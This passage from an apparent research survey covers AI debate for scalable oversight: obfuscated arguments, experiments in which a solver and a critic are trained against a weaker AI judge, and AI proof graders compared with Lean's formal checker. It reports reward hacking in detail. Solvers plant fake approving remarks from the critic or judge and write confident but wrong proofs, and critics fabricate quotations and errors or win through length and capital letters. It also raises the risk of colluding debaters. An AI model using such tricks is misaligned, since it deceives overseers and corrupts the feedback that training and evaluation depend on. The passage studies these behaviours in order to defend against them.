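Alice also loses whenever she argues honestly for a right answer that depends on a delicate argument. In a single run at depth 3, she might win with probability as high as 63/64 by inventing robust evidence for the wrong answer. Judges who repeat the debate often enough will reject both answers, so they won't be misled, but a developer who trains her on the results of single runs would reward her for lying.

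Work on the new protocol also led to a correction of the old one. Li, Xun and Chen found an error in the main theorem of the 2025 paper, where stability was defined by the probability of each subclaim given the others. In the July 2026 revision, Brown-Cohen and colleagues define it by the overall probability that each subclaim is wrong, and they show that this kind of stability is equivalent to low fractional block sensitivity. The difference matters because Bob can call each of ten essential subclaims 90% likely while making it certain that one of them is false.

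In the corrected theorem, an honest Alice earns at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), instead of roughly 1/*n* for a question of *n* bits. The new minimum is about 0.004 when ρ is 4 and *d* is 3. The exponential factor in the bound on Bob's computation rose from 2^(2*q*) to 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims per round. For ten subclaims, that makes the bound about a thousand times larger. The new protocol avoids this computation because Bob doesn't have to estimate any probabilities.

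### Which arguments are robust enough

An argument qualifies if its conclusion would still hold after losing a fair amount of its support. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect this where people reach a conclusion by combining many uncertain pieces of evidence, as in empirical science and legal argument. But having many pieces of evidence isn't enough. In the table, reducing the cited papers from 66 to 55 makes a lie at depth 3 about 13 times harder to find, even though 55 to 44 would be a comfortable majority in most votes.

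A long deductive chain doesn't qualify, as Barnes noted in reply to Brown-Cohen and Irving, because a single mistake anywhere could overturn the conclusion. Grouping the steps differently doesn't help. If Alice splits a chain of 1,024 steps in half ten times, each split has a sensitivity of only 2 and would pass a limit of 4. Bob's chance of reaching the false step is still 1/2 at each level, or 1 in 1,024 overall, which is no better than picking a step at random. The argument that RSA-2048 has no factors has the same form but takes about 1,024 halvings, so no feasible number of debates would be likely to find the false step.

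Extra evidence for each step doesn't protect a chain of steps from a dishonest debater either. Suppose an argument has 100 essential steps, and Alice supports each one with 99 studies that she says all agree. A step then fails only if at least 50 of its studies are wrong, so scattered mistakes by the judge do much less harm. But a dishonest Alice still needs only one false step, which can be any of the 100. The sensitivity of the whole argument is about 198, compared with 100 if people judged each step directly.

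An argument can depend on a few essential steps and still be practical to check. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that most real computations depend on at least one step that has no backup. For example, a debater may have to spell out what a vague question means before offering any evidence, and a mistake there could ruin everything that follows. If the literature argument also required one such step, its sensitivity would rise from about 3.9 to 4.9, and Bob would check that step about 20% of the time. At depth 3, he would need about 116 runs on average to catch a well-hidden lie, compared with 59 without the extra step. AISI also expects deliberate mistakes at such points to do more damage than accidental ones, and asks whether a theorem could make use of the difference.

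Many useful arguments mix both kinds of reasoning. A claim that a program usually works can rest on many overlapping tests, but a claim that it has no security holes fails if there is even one. The honest arguments in the 2020 physics debates also depended heavily on individual steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having software check formal proofs of the mathematical subclaims and using debate for the evidence that people have to weigh. That would help only if the delicate parts of an argument can be stated formally.

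Even a robust argument depends on the rule that connects the evidence to the conclusion. Li and colleagues require this rule to be easy for people to verify, and their protocol may reject arguments whose rule is not. In the literature example, people would have to agree that the 99 papers are a fair selection and that a majority of them would settle the question. If most of the papers analyse the same flawed survey, and the flaw is invisible within any single paper, Alice can report every paper accurately and still win with a false conclusion. AISI lists how to recognise independent evidence among its open questions, and adds that human judges' biases are also correlated across people and over time.

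Deeper trees are also less robust to mistakes. In the tree with 970,000 leaves, where Alice claims a two-thirds majority at every level, wrong verdicts on 17³ (4,913) leaves, about one in 200, are enough to reverse the conclusion. That many mistakes would almost certainly leave the conclusion unchanged if they were scattered at random. They reverse it only when they are concentrated in the same branches, as they might be if people consistently misjudge one kind of question. Irving regards such systematic human error as a weak point of debate.

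## Training debaters against a weaker AI judge

The theorems behind prover-estimator debate and its successor describe how ideal debaters would play. They don't show that training produces such debaters, and in Guan and Hou's small trial neither debater clearly improved. In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a much larger experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where a language model's verdicts supply the reward. The experiment used a simpler game, in which a model solves a problem, a critic attacks the solution and a weaker model judges. The team found that adding the critic reduced reward hacking and led to better answers, but that the critic exploited the judge unless they kept its critiques short.

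Most earlier experiments used models that hadn't been trained to debate. Debate tended to help judges who couldn't see a text that the debaters could quote, and helped less when judges could see everything. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained the debaters, and judge accuracy rose by about 4 percentage points. But the experimenters assigned the answers that the debaters defended, so the study couldn't show whether debate training improves the answers a model chooses for itself.

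### The game and its rewards

In the DeepMind experiment, Alice receives a problem like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students, and writes a solution that ends in a final answer. Bob reads the solution and writes a critique. Alice and Bob can both reason privately before they write. The judge then gives eight independent verdicts on whether Alice's final answer is correct. Alice's reward is the fraction of verdicts in her favour, and Bob's is the rest, so if six favour Alice, she gets 0.75 and he gets 0.25.

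A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class learns both roles. The judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stays fixed throughout training. On its own, the judge solves about 67% of the held-out validation problems. The model in training starts slightly below that level and soon surpasses it. This setup imitates a developer using an older model to supervise the training of a newer one.

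For each problem, the training system picks one turn at random, either Alice's solution or Bob's critique. It generates everything before that turn once, samples several versions of the turn, and continues the debate from each version to the end. Differences in reward reflect how good each version was, since everything before it was the same.

Kenton and colleagues compared debate with two ways of training Alice alone. In the single-player condition, the judge saw her solution without any critique. In the true-reward condition, an answer key replaced the judge. In the debate and single-player conditions, the researchers used the key only to measure the results.

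They tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. If *TP* and *FP* are the numbers of correct and wrong answers the judge accepts, and *TN* and *FN* the numbers of wrong and correct answers it rejects, the coefficient is

(*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)).

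Suppose 700 of 1,000 answers are correct, and a judge accepts 95% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. The judge's MCC is 0.61. If training raises those acceptance rates to 99% and 90%, Alice's average reward rises from 0.79 to 0.96, but the MCC falls to 0.22. Kenton and colleagues count a falling MCC during training as reward hacking.

### Peak accuracy and what happened after it

| What supplied the reward | Peak accuracy on validation problems |
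|---|---|
| Judge who saw only the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge who saw the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Training against the answer key gives a rough estimate of how much the model could have gained from a perfect checker. Debate peaked at 74.74, compared with 72.63 for the single-player condition and 77.30 for the true-reward condition, so it closed 2.11 points of a 4.67-point gap, or about 45%. This percentage is imprecise because the true-reward condition was a single training run. If its peak had been one point lower, the share would have been 57%, and if it had been one point higher, 37%. Debate's lead over the single-player condition is based on four debate runs and three single-player runs. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate's peak is higher at 99.9%, but they admit that this is overconfident because their calculation treats repeated attempts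 at the same problem as independent.

The difference after the peak matters more. In the single-player condition, accuracy soon began to fall while the reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for many more training steps. A developer with an answer key could stop a single-player run at peak accuracy and lose only about two percentage points compared with debate. But a developer who needs an AI judge has no answer key, and can't tell from the rising reward when to stop.

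Debate took longer to peak, partly because only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions and partly because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep two-player training stable. They also matched each player against slightly earlier and later versions of the opponent. Bob stopped improving consistently about a quarter of the way through training, and Alice at around 40%. Neither player was learning much during the later period of stability, so it is unclear whether that stability would last if the critic or the solver kept improving.

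### How Alice won over the judge

Without a critic, Alice learned to sound authoritative, skip steps and sometimes declare the problem itself flawed. She also began writing approving comments into her solutions as if they came from Bob or the judge. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, and they tended to repeat her steps and accept claims she hadn't justified.

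In one published example, a boss places nine letters on a secretary's pile during the day, in order from 1 to 9. The secretary always types the top letter, and has typed letter 8 by lunchtime. The question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch. Alice reasoned that any of letters 1 to 7 might still be on the pile and that the secretary would type letter 9 next, giving 2^7 = 128 orders. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or may receive it at any point in the afternoon. If *k* earlier letters remain, there are *k* + 2 possible orders instead of one, and the total is 704. Alice's solution included imagined remarks from Bob and the judge that her logic was sound. The real judge agreed, although its summary of her argument had the secretary typing letter 9 last instead of first.

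Kenton and colleagues also found that gains in the judge's reward carried over to new problems better than gains in the answer key's reward did, and that the difference grew when they trained on only a fifth of the problems. They suggest this is because tricks like these work on almost any problem, whereas mathematical skill is more specific. A few problems on which the judge is easy to fool may therefore be enough to teach a model to fool it everywhere.

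Late in debate training, Alice still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, but she didn't develop the other habits. Bob learned to point out steps she had skipped. In one problem, she found a lower bound for a sum of three positive numbers and assumed the sum could equal that bound. Bob wrote, within his 100-word limit, that the three numbers would then have to be the solutions of an equation that has only one real solution. The judge checked this and ruled against her.

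### Weakened judges and misaligned players

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, so that it could rarely solve a problem itself. Without a critique, Alice exploited this judge faster than the standard one. Adding a critique helped, and a rebuttal from Alice helped further. With both, the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the standard judge with only a critique. The rebuttal had not helped the standard judge in preliminary tests, since its verdicts were already remaining accurate.

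The debates themselves got worse. With the weakened judge, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution and accused her of misreading problems. His valid criticisms were mostly about copying mistakes. In her rebuttals, Alice used capital letters and made accusations of her own. The researchers still found the three-turn version somewhat encouraging, because Alice's original solutions improved and the judge focused more on the mathematics.

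In another test, the researchers instructed Alice to give a convincing wrong answer. At first she often complied, sometimes giving herself away by writing that she was supposed to be wrong. Training then taught her to ignore the instruction, and her accuracy peaked at about its usual level, with or without a critic. Evidently, she could earn reward more easily by solving the problem than by defending a deliberate mistake. When the researchers also told Bob to mislead the weakened judge, he kept fabricating errors throughout training and the judge's verdicts got worse, yet Alice's peak accuracy was about as high as in ordinary debate. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test. Training can override an instruction in a prompt more easily than a goal that a model has already learned.

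### Remedies without a trained critic

Two attempts to protect the judge without a second player made matters worse. In the first, the judge compared two of Alice's solutions and rewarded the one it judged better. A correct solution was supposed to expose a wrong one beside it, but the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness, and hacking began sooner than with single solutions. In the second, Alice had to write in short numbered steps so the judge could check each one. Her accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster, perhaps because she put effort into the format instead of the problem.

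In preliminary tests, debate did no better than the single-player condition when draws were allowed or when the critic didn't learn. Kenton and colleagues conclude that Bob has to train alongside Alice.

They also tested whether Bob's ability limits the method, by training him with the answer key against a fixed Alice. He learned to classify her answers as right or wrong reasonably well, but improved only slowly when he had to bring the judge to the correct verdict. The judge may be too inconsistent to give him a clear signal, or may too rarely change its first verdict.

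### The critic's own exploitation of the judge

Both critics and solvers can engage in judge hacking, meaning reward hacking against a judge. In early experiments without a length limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he won nearly every debate, because the judge favoured long responses. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a shorter account of the work by Brown-Cohen and Kenton, reports that Alice's accuracy then collapsed. If the judge rejects right and wrong answers alike, Alice can't learn from her reward which answers are right.

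The researchers contained this by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and deducting reward in proportion to any excess. They did not limit the length of Bob's private reasoning. Training went similarly under all three limits, although at 150 words Bob became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. Kenton and colleagues now think judge hacking is the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players.

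The length limit may leave Bob too little room to explain a subtle error to a weaker judge. A 150-word critique can name a false step in a contest solution, but it may be too short to show why an assumption in a research plan fails. The limit also doesn't make Bob honest. One version of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often conceded. By the end he rarely did, and he behaved the same way as a Bob told to attack every solution. If he found no real error, he quibbled over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. This seldom won him a majority of the eight verdicts.

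Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept some dishonesty from Bob because developers would discard him after training and keep only Alice's first answer. They compare him to a defence lawyer who argues the client's case as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. His argument should work better when Alice has made a mistake. They admit that Bob fell short of this ideal by using bold type and capital letters and demanding that the judge find a catastrophic flaw. He also moves second, so he can adapt his attack to her solution, while she has to prepare for every attack in advance.

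### Better answers from a less accurate judge

In work from July 2026 that Kenton and colleagues discuss, Wells and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters to solve problems from MATH, an older and easier collection, and to criticise solutions. The judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The proposed answers grew more accurate throughout training, and their final accuracy fell between that of a model trained on the judge's verdicts alone and that of one trained with an answer key. But the critic kept winning, and the judge rejected more and more correct answers.

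The critic had learned to denounce every solution in harsh, emotional language. In a longer version, where the critic spoke twice, it first agreed that the solution looked right, then attacked it in its final statement, when the solver could no longer reply. In this version, the judge's agreement with the truth fell sharply after about 50 training steps. Using the Qwen model itself as the judge slowed this decline but didn't prevent it.

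Answers can still improve under such a judge as long as correct ones receive a higher average reward than wrong ones. Suppose the critic's criticism reduces the judge's acceptance rate from 90% to 30% for correct answers and from 30% to 5% for wrong ones. The difference between the two rates shrinks from 60 to 25 percentage points but stays positive. Bob's unlimited critiques may have brought this difference close to zero for the DeepMind judge.

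Wells and colleagues care most about the quality of the answers, but they consider the judge hacking perhaps their most important observation. They blame the rules, which always reward the critic for a rejection and let it speak last. Possible fixes include penalizing critiques that the solver can show to be spurious and having both sides write their final statements at the same time. Wells and colleagues hadn't yet tested either fix.

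Their evidence is also more limited than DeepMind's. The published curves come from one run per condition, and they had put more work into the debate prompts than into the single-player baseline prompts. Kenton and colleagues add that the Qwen model could solve most of the problems before training, and suggest that this is why Wells and colleagues limited it to short reasoning. Debate had no clear advantage over the other conditions with the Qwen judge, probably because that judge could classify nearly every answer correctly without help.

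### Whether the critic has to learn

Gould and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment tried to separate the effect of having a critic from the effect of optimizing one. They used best-of-N instead of training. For each of 28 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of every solution and 20 rebuttals to every critique. That is more than 50,000 pieces of text per question and cost about $500. A Qwen model judged each debate by estimating the probability that the solution was correct.

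The team could use this collection to calculate the effect of selection at any strength. An optimized critic picks the critique that most lowers the judge's score for a solution, and an optimized proposer then picks the solution whose score remains highest. On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised the score but lowered accuracy. Adding an ordinary critique to each solution reversed the loss, but selecting the most damaging critiques brought no further measurable gain. Rebuttals raised accuracy on programming problems and visual puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs, where letting the solver think longer helped more than debate.

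A follow-up analysis found that averaging the judge's score over many ordinary critiques improved accuracy a lot. Using the same critiques to find the most damaging one added little, except on programming problems with rebuttals. This suggests that much of the benefit of extra critiques comes from giving the judge several independent looks at a solution, which doesn't require an adversary.

Optimizing the critic did help on some programming problems, typically where the strongest critiques included a specific case that the program got wrong. In one problem, the program used a formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a branching network. The critique that reduced the judge's score to zero applied the formula to a centre with two branches of length one. It correctly stated that the formula gives 6, but claimed that the right value is 4. The judge reached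 the right verdict, because the formula is wrong, but it relied on a miscalculated counterexample. The right value is 5, because the first step reaches one end, and each later attempt to reach the other takes two steps and succeeds half the time, which adds four steps on average.

These results seem to conflict with DeepMind's conclusion that the critic must train alongside the solver. Both findings are tentative, since DeepMind's came from preliminary runs and Arcadia Alignment can't rule out small gains from optimizing the critic. Best-of-N also leaves the model unchanged, so the model can't learn a habit and apply it to every question, as Alice did when she learned to imitate the judge. A fixed critic may catch the mistakes a model makes before training but miss the tricks it learns later. Arcadia Alignment plans to compare its method with full training runs.

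### What a weak judge gets from a critic

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied a less adversarial setup, again without training, in which the critic could agree with the solution. The judge saw the problem, the proposed answer, and arguments from both the proposer and the critic. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, only the proposer argued. The experiments used programming problems and abstract visual puzzles and tested five pairs of models, each a stronger debater and a weaker judge from the same family.

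They scored the judge by macro-F1, which averages how well it identifies correct answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. If 61% of answers are correct, a judge that accepts everything is 61% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.38. Debate beat consultancy by 7 to 16 percentage points for three pairs and made no clear difference for two. Where debate helped, the judge's false acceptance rate fell by 7 to 10 points, and the rate at which it rejected correct answers changed little.

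In the three pairs that benefited, the critic was better at classifying answers than the judge was with the answer alone, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairs, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge tended to summarise its criticism as if it were testimony. The judge gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 82% of the correct verdicts examined under consultancy, but in only 31% under debate. The debaters in all five pairs were better at checking solutions than at writing them, so that alone isn't enough for a pair to benefit. The critic's advantage and the judge's checking plausibly predict which pairs benefit, but this hypothesis rests on only five pairs and still needs testing on others.

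*When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), by the same researchers, adds mathematics and reports that debate helped in five of eight combinations of models and tasks. The results in its table are less favourable to debate when it is compared with a judge that sees the answer without any argument.

| Debater / judge | Task | Answer alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
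| Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | Code | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | Mathematics | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | Code | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | Mathematics | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

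In mathematics, all three judges did worse after hearing the proposer defend the answer than they did with the answer alone. For gpt-oss, debate only brought performance back to the answer-alone level. Compared with the answer alone, debate clearly helped in four of the eight combinations. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement rather than from later rounds of argument.

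Even judges that seemed to check carefully relied heavily on the critic. On the programming problems, the larger Qwen judge's recall (the share of cases it classified correctly) was 88% when the critic was right and 47% when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop arises because critics tend to make mistakes on harder problems, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge was mostly "rubber stamping". Such a judge does well with an honest critic but would be easily misled by a critic trained with a reward for every rejection.

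Julian Michael, who worked on earlier debate studies, objected that a critic who can agree isn't an adversary, so the experiment tests an assisted grader rather than debate. The researchers accepted the description and said they intended to train models in both the cooperative and the adversarial game.

Results for other AI judges vary too. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the accuracy of human judges from 41% to 58%. As judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Panels of up to seven AI judges didn't significantly improve on their initial accuracy. When similar models deliberated together, correct minorities yielded to the majority more often than incorrect ones did.

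### Why mathematics seldom tests obfuscated arguments

A flaw is hard to hide in the solution to a contest problem. The solution is short enough for Bob and the judge to read every line, and they can try to work out the numerical answer themselves. A judge who gets a different number can reject Alice's answer without finding her mistake. Neither reading every line nor working out the answer independently works against an obfuscated argument.

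The DeepMind rules removed part of debate's intended benefit, which was that the judge would only have to confirm a single mistake. The judge had to rule on the final answer, and a proven error in the reasoning didn't show that the answer was wrong, because a flawed solution can still end in the right number. Kenton and colleagues point out that the judge may then have to solve the whole problem, which is harder.

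One of Bob's prompts did allow for flaws he couldn't find, telling him not to call a solution correct merely because he had found nothing wrong, and to direct the judge to the part that most needed checking. But nobody planted flaws that were hard to find, or measured whether training made Alice's mistakes harder to find. Elasky and colleagues say that the concern about obfuscated arguments doesn't directly apply to their protocol, because the theory assumes one argument and one rebuttal. That reason is weak, since the problem first appeared in debates with many rounds. A better reason is that, in their tasks, a single failing input or wrong cell in a grid is enough to refute an answer.

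None of the three teams that have studied debaters, whether trained or optimized, has tried fuzzy tasks, such as judging a research plan or the quality of a long report, which have no answer key. Developers most need AI judges for these tasks, and a persuasive wrong answer may be much harder to tell from a sound one in them than in mathematics. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training smaller models on such tasks and using a stronger judge, kept out of training, in place of an answer key. That judge would also make errors, and if it came from the same family as the training judge, the same arguments might fool both.

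Debate training also depends on both players trying to win. Models that already shared a goal could cooperate to deceive the judge, with Bob attacking harmless details and ignoring the real flaw. Brown-Cohen and Kenton therefore propose starting with models that are not yet misaligned enough to collude, and relying on competition for reward to keep them from learning to do so.

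## Mathematical proofs that persuade but are wrong

In the debate experiments on contest mathematics, a judge could work out the final number and ignore the reasoning. With a proof, the question already gives the statement to prove, so the checker has to decide whether the steps establish it. A single false step can invalidate a proof of any length, so long proofs are the kind of fragile argument that debate protocols can't check efficiently. Mathematicians can use human referees, AI graders that read proofs in ordinary language, or programs that check proofs written in a formal language. Referees and graders may accept a wrong proof because it is convincing, but a proof's persuasiveness doesn't affect a formal checker's result.

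### Honest errors that referees accepted

In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that regions sharing a border have different colours (the four-colour theorem). Mathematicians accepted the proof for eleven years.

Kempe used the fact that every map has a region with at most five neighbours. He set that region aside, took a four-colouring of the rest, and tried to recolour the neighbours so that one colour became free for the missing region. For the recolouring, he used chains. A red-green chain, for example, consists of all the red and green regions connected to a starting region through only red and green regions. Swapping red and green throughout a chain leaves the colouring valid.

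In the hard case, the missing region has five neighbours, coloured blue, red, blue, green and yellow in order around it. If the red-green chain from the red neighbour doesn't reach the green one, swapping the chain's colours turns the red neighbour green and frees red for the missing region. The same works for the red-yellow chain. If both chains do connect, the red-green chain separates the second blue neighbour from the yellow one, so a blue-yellow swap can turn that blue neighbour yellow. The red-yellow chain separates the first blue neighbour from the green one, so a blue-green swap can turn that blue neighbour green. Kempe concluded that making both swaps would free blue.

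Either swap works alone. But the two walls can cross at a red region, and then the first swap may recolour part of the second wall and open a gap in it. The blue-green chain can then run through the gap to the green neighbour, and the second swap turns that neighbour blue. Percy Heawood exposed the error in 1890 with a map on which Kempe's recolouring fails. Heawood's map can still be coloured with four colours, so it refuted the proof but not the theorem. Kempe couldn't repair the proof, and the theorem had no accepted proof until Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken produced one with a computer in 1976.

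Kempe's error is easy to confirm once someone points to the crossing, but readers missed it because each swap was sound when checked separately. Some later errors lasted longer. The Chinese news article *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (Huxiu, 2026) recounts how Vladimir Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal in 2002, found around 1999–2000 that a key lemma in his earlier work was false. In 2013 he confirmed that a result from 1989 was also wrong, although a counterexample had been in circulation since 1998. He stopped believing that people could reliably check complicated proofs and turned to computer checking. *Not Lean in the wild* (Gadgil, 2026) reports that a key step in Frank Quinn's 1986 work on four-dimensional spaces had an incorrect justification, but the conclusion still holds because later authors found arguments that bypass it.

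These examples give a baseline for honest error. The mathematicians were trying to be right and often had good reasons to believe their conclusions. Nobody had searched through thousands of attempts to select mistakes that referees would overlook. The examples don't give a false acceptance rate for referees, since nobody knows how many wrong proofs remain undetected.

### What a grader's reward can teach

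An AI grader is a language model that reads a proof and scores it. When the score is used as a reward, the model that writes the proofs becomes more likely to produce whatever scored well. Suppose only 1% of its attempts on hard problems are correct, and the grader accepts all of those and 5% of the wrong ones. About five in six accepted proofs are then wrong. A correct proof still earns a far higher reward on average than a wrong one, so training may help at first. But the wrong proofs that earn rewards are the ones whose flaws the grader misses. Such a proof may cover a gap with "it is easy to see", apply a famous theorem whose conditions don't hold, or leave one case out of a long list. These habits, like the tricks that Alice learned in DeepMind's single-player training, work on almost any problem, so a model can learn to write orderly, confident proofs that are wrong, even if nobody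 asks it to deceive.

Rewarding correct final answers removes the need to grade proofs, but it doesn't teach a model to prove things. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, point out that a model can reach the right number through bad logic or lucky mistakes, and that many theorems have no numerical answer to check. They found that models trained this way still wrote invalid proofs and, when grading, often accepted proofs with obvious flaws.

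### A grader whose criticism is checked

Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek set out to train a better grader and then train a prover against it. They collected 17,503 contest problems requiring proofs, had an earlier model write solutions, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. The mathematicians gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to one with a fatal flaw. The grader had to write a critique and then a score. Its reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and the mathematician's.

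This reward had a loophole: if an expert had given a proof 0, the grader earned full reward for also giving it 0, even if the flaw it described didn't exist. An invented flaw would be useless to anyone trying to repair the proof. The researchers therefore trained a second model on experts' ratings of critiques. This model judges whether the alleged flaws are real and whether they justify the score, and its rating multiplies the grader's reward. The average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores.

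The second model both supplied the reward and measured the results, so some of that rise may reflect critiques that had become better at getting its approval. Its task is easier than the grader's, since confirming a named flaw takes less work than finding one. But because it checks only the flaws the grader names, it mainly guards against false alarms and offers little protection when the grader misses a flaw.

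The prover then trained on the grader's scores. At first it tended to declare its own proofs correct even when the grader easily found flaws in them. Shao and colleagues therefore made it write an assessment of each proof and gave it 76% of its reward for the proof and 24% for the assessment. The assessment's share depended on how close its score came to the grader's and on how well it justified that score. If the justifications are perfect, the formula gives these rewards:

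| Grader's score for the proof | Prover's score for its own proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Admitting a flaw earns a higher reward than denying one that the grader has seen. The best strategy is to find and fix flaws before submitting. But every reward depends on the grader's score, not on whether the proof is correct. A wrong proof can earn the full reward of 1 if it fools the grader and comes with an assessment that calls it perfect.

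The researchers retrained the grader on new proofs in each round so that it could keep up with the prover. Experts labelled these proofs at first, with help from the grader's critiques, but models did all the labelling in the last two rounds. The grader checked each proof many times, and the second model reviewed every alleged flaw. If enough of the critiques that gave the lowest score held up, the proof got that score. If no check produced a valid criticism, the proof got a score of 1. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. They report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement.

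Kirchner and colleagues also retrained their checker after each round, but they used known answers to identify wrong solutions. Here, a proof with a flaw that the models can't detect gets a label of 1, so the next grader is trained to accept such proofs. Repeated checking helps only with flaws that the grader sometimes detects. If one check catches a flaw 5% of the time, the flaw gets past 64 independent checks about 4% of the time. If one check catches it 0.5% of the time, that rises to about 73%. These figures assume that the checks are independent, but checks by the same model aren't.

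### How the trained prover did

For the hardest problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 searched for a proof that passed 64 checks in a row. It started with 64 attempts. In each round, it paired each of the 64 highest-scoring proofs with eight critiques and wrote a revision for every pair. Over the maximum of 16 rounds, this produces 8,192 revisions for one problem, so the search selects strongly for proofs that the grader will accept.

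Mathematicians then assessed the best proof for each problem. They judged the proofs complete for five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, four of six from China's 2024 olympiad and 11 of 12 from the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. The model scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, where the best human score was 90. Each of the 20 complete solutions had passed 64 checks, and where the model failed, it usually identified the real gaps in its own proof.

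Experts did this grading, so the results are good evidence that the training produced real mathematical ability. They are weaker evidence that the grader is reliable. Shao and colleagues give no false acceptance rate. They describe no wrong proof that passed all 64 checks, but 20 successes is a small sample. Even if one in ten passing proofs were wrong, a set of 20 would all be correct about 12% of the time. Olympiad proofs are also short enough for an expert to read in full.

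On 91 in-house problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every branch of mathematics tested. This comparison is weaker evidence because the final version of the grader scored the proofs, and only DeepSeekMath-V2 had trained against earlier versions. Some of its lead could come from having learned what this grader scores highly. Experts graded the proofs for a separate set of 60 olympiad-style problems, where the model beat Google DeepMind's gold-medal system on the easier half and came close to it on the harder half.

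### How a formal checker works

A formal checker tests whether a proof is valid, regardless of how convincing it looks. The most widely used one in recent AI work is part of Lean, a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs. In Lean, a proof is an object that a program can inspect. A proof of "*A* implies *B*", for example, is a function that turns any proof of *A* into a proof of *B*. To establish *B*, the author applies this function to a proof of *A*, and Lean checks that the input is a proof of exactly *A*. The check fails if the input is missing or proves something slightly different.

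A small part of Lean called the kernel does this checking. Everything else, including search programs and AI systems that help write proofs, can be unreliable without making the verdict unreliable, because the kernel checks whatever they produce. *The State of Lean* (de Moura, 2026) notes that users can also export a proof and check it independently. Comments, a confident tone and the author's reputation don't affect the verdict, and an author can't replace a missing step with the word "clearly". If the kernel has no bugs, a formal proof that passes is correct, whether its author was a careful mathematician or a model trained for months to get past the check.

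Lean also rejects nearly every correct proof in its published form. A proof for human readers skips many obvious steps and builds on centuries of published work, as Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains, while Lean needs every step and starts from the small part of mathematics that people have already formalized. Formal proofs are therefore longer, and Computational Complexity (2026) uses the term "de Bruijn factor" for the length of the formal proof divided by the length of the human one. Until recently, the extra work kept formal checking out of most research.

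AI systems can now help produce proofs too long for a human referee to check in practice. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 with the company's model Claude and published the proof as roughly 17 million lines of Lean. A referee who read one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, every day, would need about 16 years to finish it. According to the Hindustan Times article *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the organisation that develops Lean checked the proof and declared full confidence in it a day after Alpöge's announcement.

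### The classification of finite simple groups

The largest formal proof so far covers a theorem whose human proof almost nobody could check as a whole. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as primes are of whole numbers. The classification theorem lists them all: the cyclic groups of prime size, the alternating groups, 16 infinite families of groups of Lie type, and 26 exceptions. About 100 mathematicians wrote the proof in more than 500 articles, which total roughly 15,000 pages.

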